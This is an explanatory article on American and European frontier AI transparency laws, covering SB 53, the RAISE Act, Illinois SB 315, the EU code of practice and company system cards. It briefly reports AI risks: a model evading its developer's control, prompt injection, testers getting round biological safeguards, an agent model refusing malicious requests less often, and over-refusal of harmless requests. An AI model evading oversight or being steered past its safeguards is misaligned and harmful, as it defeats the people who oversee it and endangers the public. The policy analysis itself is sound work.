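# Transparency requirements for frontier AI companies, and who funds the campaign for them

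## What are AI companies being asked to disclose, and why?

Transparency requirements for frontier AI companies are laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about those models and their risks, or to give it to the state. California passed the first such American law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share a core template, so California's wording matters in other states too.

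The laws apply to foundation models, which are AI models that learn from broad data, produce many kinds of output and adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier model", and a company that trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

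### Who tells what to whom

For legal purposes, transparency works better as a relation between someone who discloses, a piece of information, and someone who receives it than as a quality a company has more or less of. A company that confidentially sends a state agency a full account of a dangerous experiment is transparent only to that agency.

SB 53 sets up several of these relations. The table follows the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

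| Who discloses | What | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Its framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Frontier developer | A transparency report on each new model it releases | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Large frontier developer | Summaries of risk assessments for models it uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
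| Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | The same office, or police and safety agencies in an emergency | Only as anonymised yearly totals |
| Employee who works on these risks | Serious dangers or breaches of the law | State attorney general, a federal authority, or a responsible colleague | Only as anonymised yearly totals |

In the last row, SB 53 forbids companies to silence or punish employees who speak, though unlike the other rows it doesn't require disclosure. This protection matters because every other row depends on what the company decides to write down. Illinois adds another recipient, an independent auditor, who can compare a company's public claims with its private records.

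Journalists and academics can freely use a published document, but a company will put less in it. A company can give an agency more sensitive material, but the public then has to trust the agency to read it and act.

### The risks in question

Most of the information concerns what SB 53 calls catastrophic risk. The definition has two parts, and a risk must meet both.

One half is about scale. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The other half is about how the harm comes about. In that incident, the model must be doing one of these things:

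- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Even then, the definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Hiring discrimination and mass job losses do not qualify either, however many people they affect, because neither happens in one of the listed ways.

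Small changes of wording made a large difference to what California's SB 53 covers. In July 2025 the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The enacted law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A gang that directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network would have fitted the July wording, but seems to fall outside the final one unless the model also escapes the gang's control. The July bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the law requires a single incident. But the legislature also broadened the definition by lowering the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial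 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens its definition in the same terms as California's, with the figure of 50.

### Disclosing a risk and reducing it

A duty to disclose is different from a duty to act safely, as a comparison of SB 53 with an earlier bill shows. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they started training, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to take reasonable measures against critical harm. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 contains no such ban and sets no minimum level of safety.

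SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 only require developers to state whether they had that ability, so a company could have complied by answering "no". The enacted law omits this disclosure requirement too.

The distinction between the two kinds of duty is less clear in one case. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes the company's published promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework itself and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nothing in the law prevents the new version from being weaker. The duty to comply therefore holds a company only to its own promises, so a company that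 promises little and does what it promised faces no penalty under it.

California's legislators acknowledged this limit. They wrote in their findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the sentence almost word for word. It is a statement of intent in both laws, and no operative section of California's law turns it into a general duty of care.

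### The evidence gap

The main argument for asking only for information is that outsiders currently know too little to do much else well. The fullest statement of it comes from a working group of academics that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier developers "possess the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what risks they carry. A company can test a model for months before anyone outside touches it, and it sees the failed safeguards, the alarming test results, and the version it chose not to release.

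Legislators who lack that evidence may impose strict rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may not get it until the harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues take this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety and respond by favouring policies that produce evidence. Disclosure can show whether stricter law is needed, so a rule requiring it is useful whichever view of the danger a legislator takes. They add that governments need the same information for more routine purposes, such as buying AI services sensibly and deciding where to focus limited enforcement effort.

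They support the argument with history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Oil companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's internal models projected warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

The working group says it does not attribute the motives of the companies in these cases to AI companies, and some commenters on its draft objected, fairly, that AI developers already publish far more than cigarette makers ever did. Independent researchers had also linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and cigarette companies still managed to confuse the debate, so access to the companies' information would have helped but would not have been enough. The case for access is stronger for AI in one respect, because scientists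 could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, whereas nobody outside a developer can study a model that exists only on the developer's own computers.

Some measurements, now two years old, also support the claim of a gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for the measures developers took against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The complaint in SB 53's findings is narrower. According to the findings, the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

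Disclosure is also limited by what companies know. Bommasani and colleagues think developers alone cannot adequately understand the risks of such a new technology, so they also recommend outside evaluation, legal protection for independent researchers, and protection for whistleblowers. They call transparency a policy instrument rather than the final goal of policy.

### The California Report's two questions

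The working group reduced the design of a disclosure rule to two questions: what information should developers disclose, and to whom?

On the first, it identified five areas where developers say little and there is a clear reason to want more: how a company obtains its training data, how it assesses and reduces risk, how it protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, how it tests before release, and what happens once people use the model. SB 53 covers risk, security and testing. It does not cover training data, which is covered by a separate 2024 California law, or usage and downstream effects, the area where the 2024 index found the least openness.

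On the second question, the group leaned towards disclosure to the public. Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have few people to look for it. Publication also puts pressure on companies to match their rivals' precautions, because others can see who has skipped one. It also partly addresses the worry that companies will produce reports that change nothing, known as "transparency washing". Many outsiders can scrutinise a published report, whereas one filed with an agency can go unread without anyone knowing.

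The group allowed exceptions to this preference. It accepted that details of a specific security flaw should go first to the people who can fix it, and that commercially sensitive material may be better sent to government. It also thought that opponents exaggerate the downsides of disclosure, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use and their competitors often know it. The claim about competitors is plausible for general descriptions of safety practice but much less so for detailed test results, on which the group offers no evidence.

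### How disclosure became the compromise

SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required outside audits, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces his veto message. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

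The working group published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote many of its recommendations into SB 53. In July the bill still included independent audits from 2030, whistleblower protection for contractors and public reporting on the risks of internal use. By September, amendments had removed the audits and the contractor protection and made the reports on internal use confidential. They had also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

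The veto message does not easily explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so its full duties reach only large companies with very large models. The message's objection that a focus on the biggest models gives false security would apply to SB 53 too. The better explanation is probably that SB 53 imposes lighter obligations.

The September analysis also records who took which side. The sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They had a broad list of supporters, including the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the University of California. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only frontier developer on the list. It argued in its letter that SB 53 would write into law what it and several rivals already did voluntarily, and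 that without a legal minimum, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Anthropic had an obvious interest, since a rule that matches its existing practice requires little change from it and may require more from less open rivals. But the argument about competition doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and the working group makes much the same one.

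The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. These last three set out their reasons in a joint letter:

- The law should look at how risky a model is and not at how rich its developer is. They cited DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company with a highly capable model.
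- It did not make clear who is responsible after an unrelated company modifies a model.
- Reports to the state could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses to hackers or foreign governments.
- California already protected whistleblowers, and a special regime for one industry would cause confusion.
- A fine of up to $1 million was out of proportion to what might be a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

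The first of these has support from the working group, which had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size and used the same example. The letter went too far in suggesting that the bill ignored smaller developers altogether, since the bill gives them some duties.

New York's law started out stricter than California's but ended up nearly the same. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced New York's own test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million,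 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois went further when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

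### Which companies the laws cover

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the computing used to train a model. Legislators use it as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists. Its main attraction is that a company can estimate its computing before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply to it.

Training-compute thresholds have well-known drawbacks. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Some recent gains also come from extra computing while a model is answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute should not be used alone and works best as a first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. SB 53 adds a second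 test based on revenue, which reflects how easily a company can handle the paperwork but doesn't measure anything about the model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore meet the European threshold but none of the three American ones. The EU regulator can also consider other criteria, such as benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold. California's officials have no comparable power to bring a particular model within the law.

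### Three invented companies

Suppose Alder had revenue of $4 billion last year and now begins a training run that it expects to take 3 × 10^26 operations. It counts as a frontier developer from the first day, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model and intends to use that much computing. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Alder must publish and follow a framework, send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, and publish a full transparency report when it releases the model, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.025% of its annual revenue.

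Birch is a start-up, well-funded by investors, that has $40 million in revenue and trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework, and its transparency report can stop at basic facts: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Birch must still report critical safety incidents, must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the section of SB 53 that sets civil penalties for breaches of the disclosure rules applies only to large frontier developers. Even if Birch's model were as dangerous as Alder's, the public might never learn whether anyone had tested it for help with biological weapons. The revenue test includes affiliates, so if a company with $600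 million in revenue took control of Birch, Birch would become a large frontier developer in the following calendar year.

Cedar, the hard case, has $2 billion in revenue but has never trained a large model from scratch. It downloads another company's openly available model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold, although neither company crossed it alone.

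The resulting model appears to be a frontier model. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it does not say that the same company must have done both. It is less clear whether Cedar is a frontier developer, which the law defines as a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Cedar has used a fifth of that amount, so on this reading no frontier developer is responsible for the model.

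A court could instead count the first 9 × 10^25 operations toward Cedar's total. The definition of a developer refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the rule that adds the original run to the total. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

The narrow reading seems somewhat better. It gives effect to the words "the person has used" and fits the Assembly committee's September analysis, which describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary computing. Under the broad reading, anyone who made a small adjustment to an open model already above the threshold would become a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies. But the narrow reading leaves a gap that companies could exploit by dividing the training between them. The trade associations had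 asked the legislature to clarify who is responsible for modified models, though their aim was to protect the original developer. New York's version may be ambiguous in the same way, since IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives that state's threshold with a similar rule for adding up computing.

### The campaign for disclosure

Public First Action is one of the most prominent groups backing laws like these. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI issues. But it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a type of American advocacy organisation that need not publicly name its donors, and Anthropic was the only one publicly known when Transformer examined its funding. The three-part relation applies to campaigns as well as AI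 companies, since voters and legislators may or may not learn who funds them.

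## What would a developer publish about its safety practices and its models?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish two kinds of document. The first is a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The second is a transparency report for each new model, which explains, among other things, how the company applied the framework to that model. SB 53's main disclosure duties, including these two, are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

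### The frontier AI framework

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. In plain words, they are:

1. Standards: how it builds national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework.
2. Thresholds: how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks whether a model has reached that point.
3. Safeguards: what it does to reduce the risk, given the results of those checks.
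4. Decisions: how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Outside assessors: how it uses third parties to assess the risks and to judge whether the safeguards work.
6. Updates: what leads it to revise the framework, and how much it must change a model before it owes the public a new transparency report.
7. Security: how it stops outsiders or its own staff from stealing or altering the weights of unreleased models.
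8. Incidents: how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
9. Governance: how it makes sure that its staff carry out everything above.
10. Internal use: how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The list sets the topics a company must cover, but the company decides what its practices will be. For instance, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to give them any particular access or act on what they find. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, treats this item as a commitment that the developer writes for itself, and contrasts it with a duty to undergo an audit.

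Most of the framework depends on thresholds, which are capabilities that the company names in advance. If tests show that a model has one of them, the company will take certain precautions before it goes further. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and to comply with its own framework, so the company must act on them. But the law doesn't specify any thresholds, tests or precautions itself. The policy analyst Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that both laws leave open how much testing a company must do to comply.

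Suppose Alder, the invented company with $4 billion in revenue, promises extra safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. A rival promises the same safeguards only once a model can design a pathogen that no expert team could. Both then train models that can help the graduate but can't outdo the experts. Alder must add the safeguards but the rival doesn't have to, even though the two models are equally dangerous. The attorney general could object that the rival's threshold misses part of the risk, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with any biological weapon. That argument seems reasonable, but the law only requires the rival to describe its approach to setting thresholds, which it has done.

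### When a company moves its own line

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much can depend on wording. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes long commentaries on new models' documentation, reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic narrowed its description of the threat from novel weapons. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to build one, but now asks whether it could stand in for scarce, world-leading human experts.

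He calls the new test strictly harder to meet, and he rejects the assumption behind it, that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. An attacker might also fail for lack of time, money or ordinary competence, and a model could help with all of those without replacing a leading virologist. Anthropic's assumption still has some basis, because a model that speeds up routine laboratory planning may add little if the attacker lacks the one person who could make the plan work.

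Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's policy described the change as a revision, while the model's system card described it as a clarification. The label could matter under SB 53. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it must publish the new version and a justification only when it makes a "material modification". California does not define "material", so a company that sincerely regards a change as a clarification may conclude that it doesn't have to explain it, even if critics think the standard has changed.

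Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to two documents, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If a company makes a promise only in a separate voluntary policy, the attorney general may be unable to enforce it as a breach of the framework, though the law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply. So to know what a company has bound itself to do, a reader has to check which document contains the promise.

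The 30-day rule also lets a company publish its justification after it has started to act on the new version, because the 30 days run from the change. If Alder loosens a threshold on 1 May, releases a model on 10 May that would have crossed the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on 30 May, it has met the deadline. But for the first 20 days after release, anyone who checked the model's transparency report against the framework on Alder's website would have been using rules that Alder no longer followed. It isn't clear that Alder could rely on the new version during those weeks, because the same section requires it both to publish a framework and to comply with it. A cautious company would publish the new framework before releasing the model.

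### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report for outside testing or for a model it keeps for its own use.

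Every frontier developer must include seven basic items. Imagine that Birch, the invented start-up with $40 million in revenue, releases a model called Catkin. Its report could read in full:

- Website: Birch's home page.
- Contact: a form on that page, which a member of staff reads.
- Release date: 3 March 2027.
- Languages: English, Spanish, Hindi and 40 others.
- Types of output: text, images and computer code.
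- Intended uses: writing, programming and research assistance.
- Restrictions: users must be adults and must not use Catkin for fraud, harassment or making weapons.

Most of this information could appear in an advertisement. The contact form has some value because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in Catkin will know where to report it, and the release date helps people identify which model they are discussing. The restrictions reveal very little about safety, though they appear to. Customers can learn from a rule against making weapons that Birch forbids it, but not whether Catkin would refuse such a request, whether Birch ever tried one, or whether Birch would notice if a customer broke the rule.

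A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. These summaries contain nearly all the safety information, and their value depends on how a company writes them. The table gives two versions of what Alder might publish about one of its models.

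| Summary | A thin version | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks." | Alder asked 40 biology graduates to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. |
| Results | "The model did not cross any threshold." | The graduates with the model scored 58% and the others 41%. Alder's threshold is 70%. On a separate hacking test the model got full marks, so the test can't show how far its ability goes. |
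| Third parties | "External experts contributed to our testing." | One outside group tested a nearly final version for two weeks, with the safeguards switched off. Alder read its report before publication and asked for two deletions. |
| Other steps | "Our safety committee approved the release." | The committee delayed the release by nine days, because testers had found a way round the safeguards against biological misuse. |

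California's law does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be. A court might decide that "did not cross any threshold" gives a conclusion without the results behind it, but a company could plausibly argue the opposite. Alder would risk breaking the ban on materially false or misleading statements if it wrote that the model had crossed no threshold but left out that its hacking test was too easy to show whether it had. It would still have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

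Any weakness in the framework also carries over to the transparency report. Alder only has to summarise the risk assessments that it conducts under its framework, so if it commits to few tests there, it will have few to report. If one of Alder's researchers ran an alarming experiment on her own initiative, Alder might lawfully leave it out of the report, as long as the omission did not make another statement misleading. Alder also explains in its framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives it a large say in how often it reports.

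### What a system card adds

A company may publish its transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card. The leading developers were publishing system cards before the law required any disclosure.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, goes well beyond the minimum. Part of it covers the same topics as the four summaries. Anthropic reports that it treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and explains that the model shares several weaknesses that counted against a CB-2 finding for an earlier model. It judges the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and says that external testing supported this. It also reports a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

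The company also reports on subjects that have little or nothing to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it:

- how the model responds to users in mental distress, and how it handles child safety;
- bias, election information and even-handedness on political topics;
- how often it refuses harmless requests;
- how well it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads;
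- how effectively a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a covert influence campaign.

Several of the results are unflattering. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. When it worked as an agent, taking actions on a computer for a user, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so they measure the model's own behaviour and overstate the danger to the public. Alder could have left these results out of its report and still complied with SB 53.

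SB 53 encourages companies to match or exceed the best practice in the industry but doesn't require it, so Anthropic could drop its election tests from its next card without breaking SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework, which leaves out the results of the election tests. Other laws against deceiving customers may apply to those results.

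The ban gives companies a mild incentive to write less about catastrophic risk, because the attorney general could challenge each claim they add. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens that incentive, and the length of recent system cards suggests that the ban hasn't stopped the leading developers from writing about the subject.

Detailed results let outsiders disagree with a company's conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biological trial from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that someone without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic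 described persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating how original a small variation was.

A company that wrote only "below the CB-2 threshold" would have hidden both the rapid improvement and the reasons for doubting its importance. The participants' opinions are fairly weak evidence, because people who have just used a tool are poor judges of how they would have managed without it. The feasibility scores seem more informative.

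Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not meet CB-2, but complains that readers can't tell what higher score would have changed that conclusion. This is a serious gap if a threshold is meant to commit a company in advance. Anthropic can reply that no single number captures the ability to make a weapon, so experts must weigh many imperfect tests together. That may well be true, but then the public document gives readers the company's judgement and supporting evidence without letting them apply the threshold themselves.

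Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's second threshold for AI autonomy. He thinks Anthropic could not confidently say this, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure concerned a newer internal model, which weakens the objection, though he considers the two models close in ability.

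A card can also show that a company has become less confident. In its earlier card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these words whether the company thinks the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

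OpenAI's cards cover similar topics. The contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows OpenAI's November card and includes biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, but they send summaries of their actual assessments to the state confidentially. A public section on internal deployment in a model's card therefore probably goes beyond what the law requires.

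### Where New York and Illinois differ

A company will mostly be able to publish the same documents in all three states. The written requirements differ only slightly, but a few of the differences could give readers more information.

New York requires more detail in the framework than California does. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California's developers describe how they approach them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, although "handles" suggests working procedures more than general principles. The words "in detail" seem more useful, because New York's attorney general could object to a framework that gave each subject one vague sentence, even though it would arguably satisfy California.

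The office that administers New York's law may also consider new publication duties without waiting for the legislature. One example, according to the New York State Senate, is a duty to publish information after a critical safety incident. That power could eventually matter more than any difference in the current text, because regulators could respond if companies' reports contained too little information.

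New York will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it. Outsiders usually can't see how much computing power a company used, so they can't be sure whether the law covers it. The list helps a little, because journalists can ask why a company they expected to find is missing. According to National Law Review, the state has opened its online portal and wants large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

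The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable form, to make claims about models easier to verify. A researcher could then compare many reports automatically, and perhaps detect that a company had stopped reporting a test. But the law doesn't list common fields or units, so if one company gives a percentage and another writes "no significant uplift", software won't be able to compare them.

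Illinois adds a third public document. From 2028 a large developer must undergo a yearly independent audit and, within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, a year after the duty to publish transparency reports. The delay should make little difference to companies that California's law covers, because their frameworks are already on their websites.

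Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the three enacted laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### What goes to regulators in Europe

The European Union requires companies to document more than California does, but most of that documentation goes to regulators and business customers. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

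The code's transparency chapter includes a form on which the company documents each model. It covers the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, its licence, its permitted uses, the main choices in its design and training, where the training data came from, and how much computing and energy the training took. The form specifies which items are for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, and which are for national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The authorities and the AI Office receive their items only on request. A downstream provider might need to know, for example, how large an input the model accepts, but has less need to know how much electricity its training used. The public has no right to see the form, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing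 some of the information in it.

A separate chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, the category that the AI Act presumes from 10^25 training operations. The company writes a framework, much as in California, and sends the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. The report goes well beyond SB 53's four summaries. It must contain:

- a description of the model's abilities and behavioural tendencies, and of how the company intends it to behave;
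- the company's reasons for thinking that the risks are acceptable, including its margin of safety and the conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk assessments, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards, and any available reports by independent outside evaluators.

The largest difference is that the European model report requires reasons. Alder could satisfy SB 53 by summarising its tests and results, without explaining why they justified a release. In the European report, it would have to explain why, and say what would undermine that justification. The random examples also help a regulator interpret the results. A score of 58% could mean that the model gave sound advice 58% of the time or that the graders were generous, and a regulator who reads some of the answers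 can begin to tell which.

The code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, a risk that SB 53 leaves out, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The other risks they must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control and cyberattacks, all of which have rough equivalents in California's law. Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns goes beyond what California requires, but it bears directly on the European code's manipulation category.

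The public gets much less information. Signatories agree to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's duty to publish does not depend on whether publication is necessary to assess or reduce risks. A European citizen may therefore have a weaker legal claim to a model's risk results than a Californian, even though the European regulator can learn far more than California's.

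This complicates the argument in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together pull American regulation towards the EU's AI Act. The two sides now agree that companies should write safety frameworks and assess similar dangers, but they still differ on who should read the results. The difference may be smaller in practice than the legal texts imply, since a company that puts a system card on its website for California has published it in Europe as well.

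### Training data and other omissions

SB 53's two public documents concern catastrophic risk, so a company can leave out other information, such as how much energy its models use. The most disputed omission is training data, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. That law's main duty has applied since January 2026.

AB 2013 covers many more companies than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to developers that make a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free. It also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). Cedar, the invented company that trained someone else's open model further, may not count as a frontier developer, but it would almost certainly have to publish a training-data disclosure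 if it offered the result to Californians.

The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website. The law lists 12 categories of information:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent;
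6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
10. the period in which it collected the data;
11. when it first used the datasets;
12. whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

AB 2013 exempts some systems, including those whose sole purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and those made for national defence and offered only to a federal body. It sets no penalty of its own. Morrison Foerster discusses California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices, as a possible means of enforcement.

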